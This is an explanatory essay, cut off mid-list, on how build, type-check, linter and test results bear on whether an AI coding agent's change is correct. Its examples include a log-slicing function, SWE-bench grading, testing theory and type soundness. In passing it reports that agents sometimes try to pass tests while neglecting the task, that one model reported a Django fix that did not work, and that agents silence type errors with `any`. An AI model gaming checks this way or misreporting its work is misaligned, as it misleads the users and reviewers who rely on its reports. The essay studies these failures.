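# What build, test and linter feedback can and cannot tell an AI coding agent about whether its changes are correct

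## How a coding agent uses its tools, and what "correct" can mean

An AI coding agent is a program in which a large language model reads source files, edits them and runs commands. A person gives it a task in ordinary language, usually a bug report or a feature request, and the agent works on the code until it judges the task done. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are examples. The edits an agent makes for one task are together called a change, or patch.

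Much of what a coding agent learns about its own change comes from compilers, type checkers, linters and tests, which programmers used long before language models. We can call any of these tools a "check", since each accepts or rejects a change automatically. But each tests for something narrower than whether the change is correct. A compiler checks whether the text is a valid program, and a test checks whether the program gives an expected result on a particular input. An agent that treats a pass as proof that its change is correct will sometimes stop while the change is still wrong.

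### A three-character fault

Suppose the task reads "return the last n lines of a log, n zero or more". The log arrives as a Python list of lines, and the agent writes this:

```python
def last_lines(lines: list[str], n: int) -> list[str]:
    return lines[-n:]
```

Square brackets with a colon cut a slice out of a list, and a negative number counts from the end, so `lines[-2:]` starts two places before the end and returns the last two lines. The function is correct for every n from 1 upwards. If n is larger than the number of lines in the log, Python returns the whole list.

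The code is wrong for n = 0. Minus zero is zero, so Python evaluates the slice as `lines[0:]`, which starts at the first line. The caller gets the entire log instead of the empty list the task requires.

The obvious repair, `lines[len(lines) - n:]`, handles zero but fails on a three-line log with n = 4, because the subtraction gives −1 and the function returns only the final line. The expression `lines[-n:] if n > 0 else []` works in all cases.

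### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the cycle runs inside Codex. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the working directory and the user's request. The model responds with either a request to use a tool or a message to the user. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The turn, which can include hundreds of tool calls, ends when the model writes a message without requesting another tool.

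For the log task, the model might first request to read the file where the function belongs. It then requests an edit, followed by the command `pytest`, which runs the project's tests. The command returns a few lines of text ending in "1 passed" and an exit code of 0. The model can then request another command, perhaps to try the function on an empty log, or write that the function is in place and the tests pass. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes nearly the same sequence for the prompt "fix the failing tests": run the suite, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the suite again.

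This basic loop doesn't require the model to run a check, or to run a second one. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary turn stops when Claude "judges it has completed the task" or needs more information. A user can instead set a goal. Each time the agent tries to stop, a second model evaluates whether the goal has been met and, if not, sends the agent back to work, until it meets the goal or uses up its allotted turns. Anthropic recommends goals that a machine can verify, such as a number of tests passed. A goal keeps the agent from giving up early, but once it is met, the agent has no further reason to look for problems that the check doesn't detect.

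### Exit codes

The exit code is a whole number that a program returns when it ends. Under the convention in GNU's *Exit Status*, part of the manual for the Bash command shell, 0 means success and any other number means failure, so different numbers can indicate different kinds of failure. For instance, Bash returns 127 when it cannot find the command.

A non-zero code therefore need not mean that a test failed. pytest's *Exit codes* lists seven values for that test runner:

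| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | pytest found tests and all of them passed |
| 1 | some tests failed |
| 2 | the user interrupted the run |
| 3 | pytest itself hit an internal error |
| 4 | the command line was wrong |
| 5 | pytest found no tests |
| 6 | the run produced more warnings than the set limit |

Only exit code 1 means that a test failed. Agents make exit codes harder to interpret by running several commands in a single action. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) counts non-zero codes across thousands of agent runs and warns that such a code may come from a test, a broken environment or another command in the same action.

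An exit code of zero can also mislead. Test output is long, so agents often run something like `pytest tests | tail -20`, where `tail` prints only the last 20 lines. According to GNU's *Pipelines*, the exit code of such a chain is that of its last command, unless the `pipefail` option is on. Since `tail` nearly always succeeds, the agent sees 0 even when tests fail.

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) documents this problem. In one repository, the instruction file named a test folder that the developers had since moved. When agents ran the documented command, pytest ran no tests, but the shell reported success because `tail` had succeeded. In 19 of 40 runs with the outdated instruction, Claude Sonnet 5.5's first check of its own fix tested nothing. The printed output did show that no tests had run, so agents usually noticed and found the right folder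 within a few calls, and nearly every run still fixed the bug. An agent that relied on the exit code alone would have had no warning that the tests hadn't run.

People build the same fault into their own systems. Lopez Perez (2025), in *The return code from the command executed is not forwarded properly*, reported that a test step for the browser engine WebKit always returned 0. In one cited run, 1,886 of 1,926 tests succeeded, and the step should have returned 40.

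### What the checks are

A compiler translates source code into a form a machine can run, and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A type checker looks for places where the program uses one kind of value but needs another, such as text where a number belongs. In Java and Rust, the compiler checks types itself. In Python, the type checker is a separate, optional tool that relies on annotations like the `n: int` above. A linter checks the code for patterns that its makers consider suspicious or untidy, such as an unused variable, a condition that can never be false, or an overlong line. All three can work without running the program.

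Tests do run it. A unit test calls one small piece of the program, typically a single function, on an input that the test's author chose. Here is the one test that the log project has for the new function:

```python
def test_last_two():
    assert last_lines(["a", "b", "c"], 2) == ["b", "c"]
```

The line that begins with `assert` is an assertion, a condition that must hold or the test fails. The expected value `["b", "c"]` is the oracle, which is whatever decides if the output for a given input is right. A script that only prints the result has no oracle, so whoever reads the printout has to judge whether the result is right. A test suite is the collection of tests that a project keeps and runs together. A large project's suite has thousands of tests.

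### Four meanings of "correct"

When developers call a change correct, they may mean that it passes the available checks. They may mean that it meets the specification (what the written task says the program must do) or the intent (what the person who set the task wants, written down or not). They may also mean that the project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, would accept it.

The agent's log function is correct only in the first sense. It passes the project's one test, but the specification says "zero or more", and the function violates it at zero.

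*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) documents a real case of the same gap in Django, a Python framework for websites. Django puts a wrapper around output streams, and calling `flush()` on the wrapper should have pushed any waiting text through to the underlying stream, but did not. The model Qwen3-Coder left `flush()` as it was and added a flush inside `write()`. Django's test for the fix writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes again, and then asserts that the underlying stream was flushed at some point. The writes alone now satisfied that assertion, so the test passed and the agent reported a fix, even though an explicit `flush()` still did nothing. The patch also crashed on output objects that can write but have no flush, which had worked before. Another model, Devstral Small 2, repaired `flush()` itself and passed the same test, so the test did not distinguish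 the correct change from the wrong one. This is only one issue, and it does not show how common such cases are.

Suppose the agent fixes the log function so that it returns an empty list when n is zero. The function now meets the specification. But the user may be looking for errors in a log where each error takes up a dozen lines, and may have written "lines" because it was the first word that came to mind, when they wanted the last n *entries*. In that case, calling the function with n = 3 returns only the end of a single error message, which matches the request as written but is no use to the user.

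Suppose instead that the user did want lines and the function does everything they hoped. A maintainer would still send the change back if the project already had a helper that does the same job without loading the whole log into memory, or if the agent had reformatted two hundred unrelated lines in the file. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents often wrote working code that developers could not use as is, because of its formatting, its general quality or a lack of tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing changes by agents from 2024 and 2025, some for poor style and some because the change did not work.

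A change that is correct in one of these four senses may not be correct in the others. It can do what its user wants and still fail a test that checks for the exact wording of an error message, and a tired maintainer can merge a faulty change.

### How SWE-bench grades a change

Most published figures on coding agents concern the first meaning, and many come from SWE-bench or a benchmark modelled on it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench from the history of twelve popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are changes that contributors propose to a project, and kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that edited the project's tests.

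For each pull request, the researchers took the repository as it stood just before the change and split the pull request in two. Edits to test files became the test patch, and the remaining edits became the reference patch, the human solution that the project had accepted. The researchers ran the tests without the reference patch and then with it, and discarded any task in which no test went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks whose tests call a function that the reference patch had introduced, because nobody could guess its name from the issue, which left 2,294 tasks.

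The agent receives the text of the issue and the old repository. When it finishes, the grading program applies the test patch and the agent's change to a clean copy and runs the tests. Every test in two groups must pass. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the reference patch and passed after it, so they are used to check for the behaviour the issue asks for. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the reference patch and check that existing behaviour still works. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test, so in a typical task only one test checks whether the agent solved the reported problem.

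The guard against breakage is limited too, because the grader runs only the tests in files that the test patch touches (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). A change that breaks something elsewhere in the project can still count as a success. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks for which three people each judged whether the issue was clear and the tests were fair. Many of the results that researchers now quote come from this version. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) surveys the benchmark's successors, including versions for Java and other languages, for issues that include images, and for longer tasks (SWE-bench Pro).

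### Visible and hidden tests

Benchmarks usually grade an agent on different tests from the ones it sees. Visible tests are the ones the agent can run while it works, including those already in the repository and any it writes itself. Hidden tests are the ones the benchmark withholds for grading. In SWE-bench, the fail-to-pass tests are hidden, but most pass-to-pass tests come from the project's existing suite, so an agent can often run them, or earlier versions of them, before it stops.

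Benchmark builders have good reason to hide tests, because an agent that can read the expected answers can write code just to produce them, and agents sometimes do try to pass the tests while neglecting the task. Hiding tests also makes "the tests passed" ambiguous. It may refer to the tests the agent saw pass before it stopped or to the hidden tests run afterwards, and the results often differ. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a program in stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own test passing also passed the hidden tests for the new feature.

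Changes that pass hidden tests are often wrong too. Suppose the log task were a SWE-bench task, with `test_last_two` already in the repository. If the person who fixed the issue had added a test for n = 0, the agent's `lines[-n:]` would pass every test the agent could run but fail the hidden one. If that person had added only a test for n = 1, the same function would count as a solution. Outside a benchmark there are no hidden tests, so the user can check the change only by running the visible tests and reading as much of the code as they have time for.

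## What a pass or a failure proves, and how much it should change one's belief

The log project's only test passes, even though the function is wrong at zero. Since the late 1960s, computer scientists have asked when passing a check could prove a program correct. They concluded that it can only under conditions that a working programmer can seldom establish. A pass that falls short of proof is still evidence, and we can use probability theory to work out how strong that evidence is.

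### Dijkstra's multiplier

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". He drew this conclusion from an argument about a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would take more than 10,000 years.

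In its lifetime, then, the circuit will perform only a tiny fraction of the multiplications it is built for. But nobody knows in advance which ones, so all of them have to be right. Someone who looks only at the circuit's inputs and outputs can only test a sample, which may miss a whole class of difficult cases. Dijkstra concluded that any convincing demonstration of correctness has to take the circuit's structure into account, and that the same holds for programs.

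This argument holds only when there are too many cases to try. Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, points out that a function with finitely many inputs can be proved correct by running it on all of them. A function of one 8-bit number has only 256 possible inputs, and a test can run them all in an instant. Even when there are infinitely many inputs, a passing test still proves that the program works on the inputs it tried.

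The remark doesn't apply to proofs either. The repaired log function, `lines[-n:] if n > 0 else []`, is short enough to prove correct by going through the cases. If n is zero, it returns an empty list. If n is between 1 and the length of the log, the slice starts n places before the end. If n is larger than that, Python returns the whole list. There are no other cases, so we know without running the function that it meets its specification for every log and every n.

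### When a finite set of tests would be enough

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, sets out their reasoning in symbols. Let D be all the possible inputs, and let OK(d) mean that the program behaves correctly on input d. The program is correct if OK(d) holds for every d in D. A test set is a selection of inputs from D, and it succeeds if the program behaves correctly on all of them. A criterion is a rule for choosing test sets, such as "include at least one empty list". Goodenough and Gerhart defined two properties that a criterion can have:

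- It is *reliable* if all the test sets that satisfy it agree, so that either every one succeeds or every one fails.
- It is *valid* if, whenever the program is wrong on some input, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion fails.

If a test selection criterion is both valid and reliable, a single successful test set that satisfies it proves the program correct. If the program had an error, validity means that some test set satisfying the criterion would fail, and reliability means that all the others would fail too, so none could have succeeded.

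It is hard to know whether a criterion has both properties. For the faulty `lines[-n:]` and a log of three lines, the rule "choose one n from 1 to 99" is reliable because every choice passes, but it isn't valid because no choice exposes the fault. "Choose one n from 0 to 99" is valid but unreliable, because n = 0 fails and n = 2 passes. "Always include zero" is both reliable and valid, since every such set fails. Yet the same rule is unreliable for the other faulty version, `lines[len(lines) - n:]`, which passes with zero alone and fails if the set also includes n = 4. To pick the right criterion, the tester has to know something about where the program might be wrong.

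According to Zhu, Hall and May's *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997), Weyuker and Ostrand showed in 1980 that every criterion is either reliable or valid for any given program, so the only difficulty is finding one that is both. Bougé describes testing with such a criterion as a special kind of proof, in which someone first proves that the criterion is good enough and a computer then runs the cases. Most test suites run the cases without that first proof.

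*Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* (Howden, 1976) proves that no procedure can construct, for every program, a test set that exposes an error if the program has one. Such a set always exists, because a single failing input is enough for a wrong program and any set will do for a correct one. But a procedure that could always find such a set would also decide, after a finite number of runs, whether any program was correct, and no general procedure can do that.

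Howden's result concerns all programs at once, but the same paper identifies classes of programs and errors for which one testing strategy is enough. A finite set of tests can also be enough if we know more about the program. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that a finite set of tests can establish that two programs are equivalent if both are known to belong to some finite collection. The expected number of tests grows no faster than the logarithm of the collection's size. If we knew that one of the three versions of the log function above was right, two tests on a three-line log, with n = 0 and n = 4, would show which one. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, aimed for a weaker result, which was to find tests that prove a program correct provided it is not "pathological".

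Programmers often make an assumption of this sort without writing it down when they divide the inputs into groups, test one from each, and expect the rest of the group to behave the same way. For the log function, natural groups are zero, numbers up to the length of the log, and numbers beyond it. A test of the last group might use n = 10 on a three-line log. The faulty `lines[len(lines) - n:]` passes that test, because the slice's start index is -7, and Python starts at the beginning of the list when a negative index reaches back past it. The same code fails for n = 4 and n = 5, so the program behaves differently within a group that looked reasonable given the specification.

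### Reading the code instead of running it

Compilers, type checkers and linters can examine a program without choosing any inputs, so they avoid the problem of sampling but face a different limit. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) proves that no general method can decide, from a program that lists a set of whole numbers, whether that set has a given property, unless every such set has the property or none does. This remains true even if only programs that always finish are considered. The usual modern version of Rice's theorem extends the result to any property of what a program does, as opposed to how its text is written.

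To see why, suppose a tool could always tell whether a function meets the log specification. For any program A, we could write a function that runs A, ignores the result, and then evaluates the repaired expression. This function meets the specification if A finishes, but not if A runs forever, because then the function never returns. The tool could therefore be used to determine whether A finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every A, so no such tool can exist.

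A tool that always answers yes or no about a program's behaviour must therefore be wrong about some programs. Its designers can accept false rejections by having it reject every program it cannot show to be safe, or accept missed faults by having it report only those it can confirm. They can also let it leave hard cases without an answer.

Rice's theorem does not prevent a tool from checking properties of a program's text, such as whether a line is too long, or from working in a restricted language whose rules make the question decidable. It also allows proofs of individual programs, like the one above. Rice noted that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". The theorem gives no error rate, so a tool that must fail on some contrived program could still be right about nearly all the code that people write.

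### The oracle problem

Goodenough and Gerhart's theory assumes that someone can tell, for each input, whether the output is right. Finding a way to tell is called the oracle problem. Weyuker, whose 1982 paper on programs without a usable oracle is a standard reference, stressed the problem's importance. In Bougé's summary, there must be a sensible way to decide whether the program has passed a test.

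*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines an oracle as a partial function, one that gives a verdict of true or false for some behaviours and no verdict for others. The paper compares it with an imaginary "ground truth" that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, so an unsound oracle can cause false acceptances. It is complete if it accepts everything that is right, so an incomplete oracle can cause false rejections. The paper notes that an oracle cannot, in general, be both sound and complete.

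An oracle can come from a formal specification, an earlier version of the program, or the expectation that a program shouldn't crash. None of these helps much with the log function. Its specification is one sentence of English, it has no earlier version, and `lines[-n:]` returns the entire log without raising an error when `n` is zero. When no automatic oracle is available, a person has to judge the output, using expectations that may never have been written down.

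Testers who don't know what each output should be can still check a relationship between outputs. This technique, called metamorphic testing, provides a partial oracle. For example, the last n lines of a log must always form the end of its last n + 1 lines. On a log of "a", "b" and "c", the faulty function returns "c" for n = 1 and all three lines for n = 0. Three lines cannot form the end of one line, so the check exposes the fault without needing an expected value. The check would still accept a function that always returned an empty list.

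The same problem limits what a failure proves. The theory assumes that the oracle is right, so one failed test shows that the program is wrong. In practice, a failed assertion shows only that the output differs from the expected value, which may itself be wrong.

### A pass as evidence

An agent deciding whether to stop usually has no proof either way. It does have a result that is more common among correct changes than among wrong ones, and Bayes' theorem gives the effect of such a result on a probability. Let p be the probability that the change is correct before the check runs. Let s be the share of correct changes that pass, and f the share of incorrect changes that pass. Then:

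```text
P(correct | pass) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)
```

Suppose a change is correct with probability p = 0.6, a correct change passes with probability s = 0.95, and a wrong one passes with probability f = 0.4. Out of 100 such changes, 60 are correct and 57 of those pass. Of the 40 wrong ones, 16 pass. So 57 of the 73 passing changes are correct, and a pass raises the probability that a change is correct from 0.60 to 0.78. Of the 27 changes that fail, 3 are correct, so a failure lowers that probability from 0.60 to 0.11. Failure is the stronger evidence here because it divides the odds that the change is correct by 12, while a pass multiplies them by about 2.4.

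The agent's belief before the check matters as well. With the same check, a pass raises the probability that a change is correct from 0.3 to only 0.50, or from 0.9 to 0.96. Large changes tend to start lower because, as Dijkstra pointed out, if a program has N parts and each is right with probability q, the whole program is right with a probability of something like q^N. With twenty parts at 0.975 each, that probability is 0.60.

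The figure that does most to determine the value of a pass is f. The table keeps p at 0.6 and s at 0.95.

| Share of wrong changes that pass (f) | Probability correct after a pass | Probability correct after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In the last row, wrong changes pass as often as correct ones, and the result carries no information at all.

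An agent rarely knows f, because estimating it requires a set of changes known to be wrong from evidence other than this check. Researchers have assembled such sets for some benchmarks, but an agent working in a company's own repository seldom has one. f also depends on the kind of mistakes the agent makes, not only on the tests. The log project's test would catch every function that returned the first n lines instead of the last, but it would miss every function that is wrong only when n is zero. If an agent keeps editing until the tests pass, nearly all of its finished changes will pass, including the wrong ones, so f for those changes approaches 1.

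### A long run of passes

If a program passes all n of its tests, and each test is an independent draw from the inputs the program meets in real use, we can put an upper limit on its failure rate. A program with failure rate r passes all n tests with probability (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence. For larger n, this is close to 3/n. Doctors use the same rule for complications they haven't yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients.

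A single test without a failure leaves the upper limit on the failure rate at 95%, which rules out very little. Ten tests without a failure lower it to 26%. Getting it below 5% takes 59, and getting it to 1% takes about 300.

Showing that a critical system fails less than once in a billion runs would take about three billion failure-free tests, or some 95 years at one test a second. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, because doing so would require far too much testing.

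The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a clean run of that length would happen less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because calculating that probability requires a prior, as in Bayes' theorem. The choice of prior matters when there are no failures in the data. After 59 passes, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives an expected rate of 1.6%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common "neutral" choice, gives 0.8%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore recommends using real prior knowledge in the calculation, and warns that using the 95% limit just to be cautious can backfire when later decisions depend on it.

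Ordinary test suites do not meet the conditions for the bound. Littlewood and Wright, who study safety-critical software, describe operational testing as running cases with the same statistical properties as real use. A developer writing unit tests instead chooses a few inputs that seem typical or risky, and the second input is often a small variation on the first. Putting the median SWE-bench task's 51 pass-to-pass tests into the formula gives a limit just under 6%, but that number would be meaningless because the project's developers picked the inputs by hand.

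When a test fails and the agent edits the code, the next run tests a different program, so earlier passes don't simply carry over. Littlewood and Wright examine how many failure-free cases to require after such a repair.

But hand-picked tests can be much better than random ones at finding faults. Suppose n is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99 and the log is never empty. The faulty function then fails only when n is zero, which is one input in a hundred. The probability that ten random tests all miss the fault is 0.99^10, or about 0.90, and it takes 299 tests to bring the probability below 0.05. A tester who reads "zero or more" and tries zero finds the fault with one test.

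Real use may also differ greatly from a uniform draw. If people never ask for zero lines, operational tests will never find the fault, and the low failure rate they measure will be accurate even though the function violates its specification. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) contrasts a "statistical" school, which wants reliability claims to rest on inference from realistic testing or operation, with a "perfectionist" one, which looks for evidence that the software has no faults. For someone reading logs by hand, a low failure rate may be all that matters. But that rate would be a poor guide if a nightly script later called the function with the number of new errors, which can be zero.

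### Checks that share a blind spot

Passing a second check is weaker evidence that a change is correct when that check tends to make the same mistakes as the first. In the earlier example, 57 correct and 16 wrong changes passed the first check. If a second check has the same s and f but makes its mistakes independently, it passes about 54 of the correct changes and 6 of the wrong ones, which raises the probability that a passing change is correct from 0.78 to 0.89. If it instead overlooks most of what the first check overlooked and passes 80% of the 16 wrong changes, the probability rises only to 0.81. If it passes exactly the same changes as the first check, the probability stays at 0.78.

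The value of a second check therefore depends on how often it catches wrong changes that have already passed the first. Suppose a suite tests the log function at n = 1, 2, 3 and 5. None of these tests checks n = 0, and once the function has passed at 2, a pass at 3 adds almost no evidence that it handles 0 correctly. Extra tests also add little when one author misreads the task and then writes both the code and the tests, because the expected values reflect the same misreading.

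Engineers met this problem when they tried to make software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program. Suppose two versions each fail on one run in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both versions fail together on one run in 100 million. But if 1% of one version's failures fall on inputs where the other also fails, perhaps because both teams mishandled the same difficult case, they fail together on one run in a million, a hundred times as often. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that engineers cannot simply assume independence, and cannot confirm it by experiment at very low failure rates. Checking the figure of one in 100 million would take about 300 million runs without a joint failure, and the second version was supposed to make that kind of testing unnecessary.

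## What a successful build or type check establishes

A build or type check can rule out certain kinds of fault in all the code it covers, including code that no test runs. But it can miss a wrong value of the right type. A Python type checker reports no errors in `last_lines`, because the function is declared to return a list of strings and `lines[-n:]` is a list of strings for every n. When n is zero, however, that list contains every line instead of none. Compilers for stricter languages would accept the same mistake.

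### The stages of a build

A build turns a project's source files into something that can run. The compiler first parses each file, working out its grammatical structure. It then connects every name to a definition and checks that each value has the right type for where it is used. In languages such as C, a linker finally joins the separately compiled files and finds the code for each call from one file to another.

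| Stage | Faults it excludes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | text that breaks the language's grammar | `return lines[-n:` without the closing bracket |
| Name resolution | names that nothing defines | `return line[-n:]`, when the parameter is `lines` |
| Type checking | values of the wrong kind | `return lines[-n]`, which gives one string instead of a list |
| Linking | calls to code that no compiled file contains | a call to `read_log` when nobody has written its body |

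Each stage of a build can miss errors even of the kind it checks for. A C linker, for example, matches functions by name only. If one file declares that `scale` takes an integer and another defines it to take a floating-point number, the program still links, but `scale` reads the wrong value for its argument when it runs.

Some languages do very little of this before a program runs. Python parses the file, but the misspelt `line` in the table causes an error only when that statement executes. Milner (1978) made the same complaint about LISP in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming*. He noted that a programmer who applies a list operation to the wrong thing may later find the program "absurdly adding a property list to an integer". For an agent working in Python, a file loading successfully is therefore much weaker evidence than a successful build in Java or Rust, unless the project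 also runs a type checker such as mypy.

### What a sound type system guarantees

Milner proved that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong". Here, going wrong means only applying an operation to a kind of value for which it is not defined, such as adding an integer to a truth value or calling an integer as a function.

Most later proofs follow Wright and Felleisen (1994), in *A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness*. Timany, Krebbers and colleagues (2024), in *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness*, give the modern version, which consists of two theorems:

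- *Progress*: a well-typed program has either finished or has a well-defined next step.
- *Preservation*: a well-typed program is still well typed after it takes a step.

A type system is sound if a program that passes the type checker never reaches a state for which the language has no rule. This holds when every well-typed program has either finished or can take a step (progress), and is still well typed after that step (preservation). Progress then applies again after each step, for as long as the program runs.

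An infinite loop satisfies both theorems because it always has a next step. So does a crash that the language defines. In Java, reading past the end of an array throws an exception, which is a well-defined step. The theorems establish only the type of the result. In a sound language, we would know that if `last_lines` returns, it returns a list of strings, but that list could be the last n lines, the first n lines or empty.

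A sound type checker also rejects some programs that would run without error, as we would expect from Rice's theorem. Milner gives the example of a function that applies another function to both halves of a pair. Using it to reverse both lists in a pair containing a list of numbers and a list of words would be harmless, but Milner's checker rejects the program because it requires both halves to have the same type. A programmer or agent then has to rewrite correct code or find a way around the checker.

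### Ways around the type checker

Most languages provide ways around their type checks. TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, is unsound by design because its makers gave up some guarantees for convenience. By default, its compiler treats the first element of any list of strings as a string, even if the list is empty and the program will get `undefined`.

The type `any`, or `Any` in Python, switches off most checking for a value. If the log function declared `lines: Any` and `n: Any`, a type checker would accept `return lines - n`, which subtracts a number from a list. A cast is more limited. It makes the checker treat a value as having the type the programmer names. Rust's `unsafe` blocks allow operations that the compiler can't verify, such as some direct memory accesses.

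Progress and preservation cover only programs that are well typed throughout, so they establish nothing about a program that uses unsafe features. Timany and colleagues point out this limit and recommend a stronger kind of proof, which can include unsafe code if someone shows that the code behaves as its type specifies. Researchers have produced such a proof for a large part of Rust, but an ordinary build does not produce one for an agent's new code.

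A compiler or type checker can also miss errors in code it never checks. C projects often put code for one operating system inside preprocessor conditionals, so a build on Linux can succeed even if the Windows code calls functions that don't exist. By default, mypy skips the bodies of functions that have no type annotations, so if an agent deletes a function's annotations, mypy stops reporting the type errors inside it.

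Agents often use escape hatches from type checking. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 type-related TypeScript pull requests by agents with 269 by people. The agents' pull requests added `any` 2.16 times on average, against 0.24 for the human ones. They also contained more type assertions, which are TypeScript's casts, and more non-null assertions, which make the compiler assume that a value isn't missing. GitHub Copilot, however, removed more uses of `any` than it added.

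The agents and the people may have worked on different tasks, and Lee and colleagues counted uses of `any` without determining how many hid a real error. Evidence from human code is also inconclusive about how much harm `any` does. *To Type or Not to Type?* (Bogner and Merkel, 2022) examined 305 TypeScript projects and found no significant correlation between the frequency of `any` and the share of commits that fix bugs. More frequent use of `any` was weakly correlated with untidier code and longer bug resolution times.

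An agent that silences a type error with `any` gets the same clean result as one that fixes the cause. Anyone who relies on the type check therefore needs to check whether the change added casts, `any` or comments that suppress errors.

### Sixteen models and a C compiler

In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (January 2026), Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi measured how access to a compiler affects language models. They had 16 models, ranging from 135 million to 70 billion parameters, solve 699 programming tasks in C. The tasks came from Rosetta Code, a public collection of programming problems.

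Each model first had a single attempt with no feedback. In a second condition, the compiler gcc tried to build the program, and if it failed, the model received its own code and the error message and tried again. The loop ended at the first successful compilation or after five attempts. Compilation rates rose by between 5.3 and 79.4 percentage points:

| Model | Parameters | Compiled, one attempt | Compiled, with gcc feedback |
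|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 2 | 135 million | 2.9% | 12.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 32.9% | 38.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 4 billion | 18.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT OSS | 20 billion | 84.3% | 97.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 92.0% | 99.9% |

Some of the gain may come from the extra attempts rather than the error messages. Kjellberg and colleagues acknowledge that a fairer comparison would also have given the models without a compiler five attempts.

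On the tasks where feedback helped most, the number of failed programs fell from 948 to 334. Undefined references fell by 86.8%. About two thirds of these were programs with no `main`, the function where a C program starts. Syntax errors fell by 75.5%, and answers that contained no code fell by 66.5%. Feedback helped less when the model had written in another language, usually Python (a 43.6% drop), or hadn't marked off the code from the surrounding text (a 35.7% drop). In those cases gcc reports a series of syntax errors that don't identify the real problem.

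The study did not measure whether the 699 programs did what the tasks required. The claim in its abstract that the compiler helped "without affecting the semantics" rests on a score for how closely a program resembles a reference solution. A program can resemble the reference solution and still be wrong, and Kjellberg and colleagues call such similarity an imperfect proxy for correctness.

They checked three tasks by hand, covering 48 pairs of a model and a task. With the compiler, the number of fully correct programs rose from 12 to 16, partly correct ones rose from 10 to 18, and incorrect ones fell from 26 to 14. Since a program that didn't compile counted as incorrect, some of that fall only reflects more programs compiling. With feedback, Llama 3.3 failed to compile only one task out of 699, but it still got the hardest of the three wrong. Three tasks are too few to estimate a rate, but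 the number of correct programs clearly rose less here than the number that compiled.

In a larger comparison, *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce 212 small changes to real C projects. Of 157 changes by the older model GPT-4o for which the project had a usable test suite, 143 compiled. They also inspected all the changes by hand and judged only 60 to be correct in the seven projects that the 157 came from. Even if all 60 were among the 157, a successful build would have raised the probability that a change was correct only from 38% to 42%.

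GPT-4o had one attempt per change and no compiler output, so these figures don't describe current agents, which usually build the project several times before they stop. Repeated building makes a successful final build even less informative, because nearly every finished change will compile whether or not it is correct.

### "If it type-checks, it probably works"

Programmers who use languages with strong type systems, such as Haskell, often say that if a program compiles, it works. Milner made a more modest claim in 1978, calling ML's type checker "a valuable filter" that catches a significant proportion of errors.

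The saying is most plausible when the type leaves little room for wrong programs. Milner's example `map` takes a function and a list and applies the function to every element. Its type specifies that it takes a function from α to β and a list of α and returns a list of β, where α and β can be any types. Because `map` has to work for every β, it can only obtain a β by applying the given function to an element of the list. If we set aside crashes, endless loops and escape hatches, a function of this type can drop, repeat or reorder elements, but it can't produce an element in any other way.

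The type of `last_lines` is far looser. A function that takes a list of strings and an integer n and returns a list of strings could return the log in capitals, or the word "error" n times. We could tighten the type by having the function take a list of any type T and return a list of T. Then every line in the result would have to come from the log, but the type still wouldn't determine which lines or in what order.

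Three kinds of fault leave the types of this function intact:

- a wrong constant, as in `lines[-n-1:]`, which usually returns one line too many
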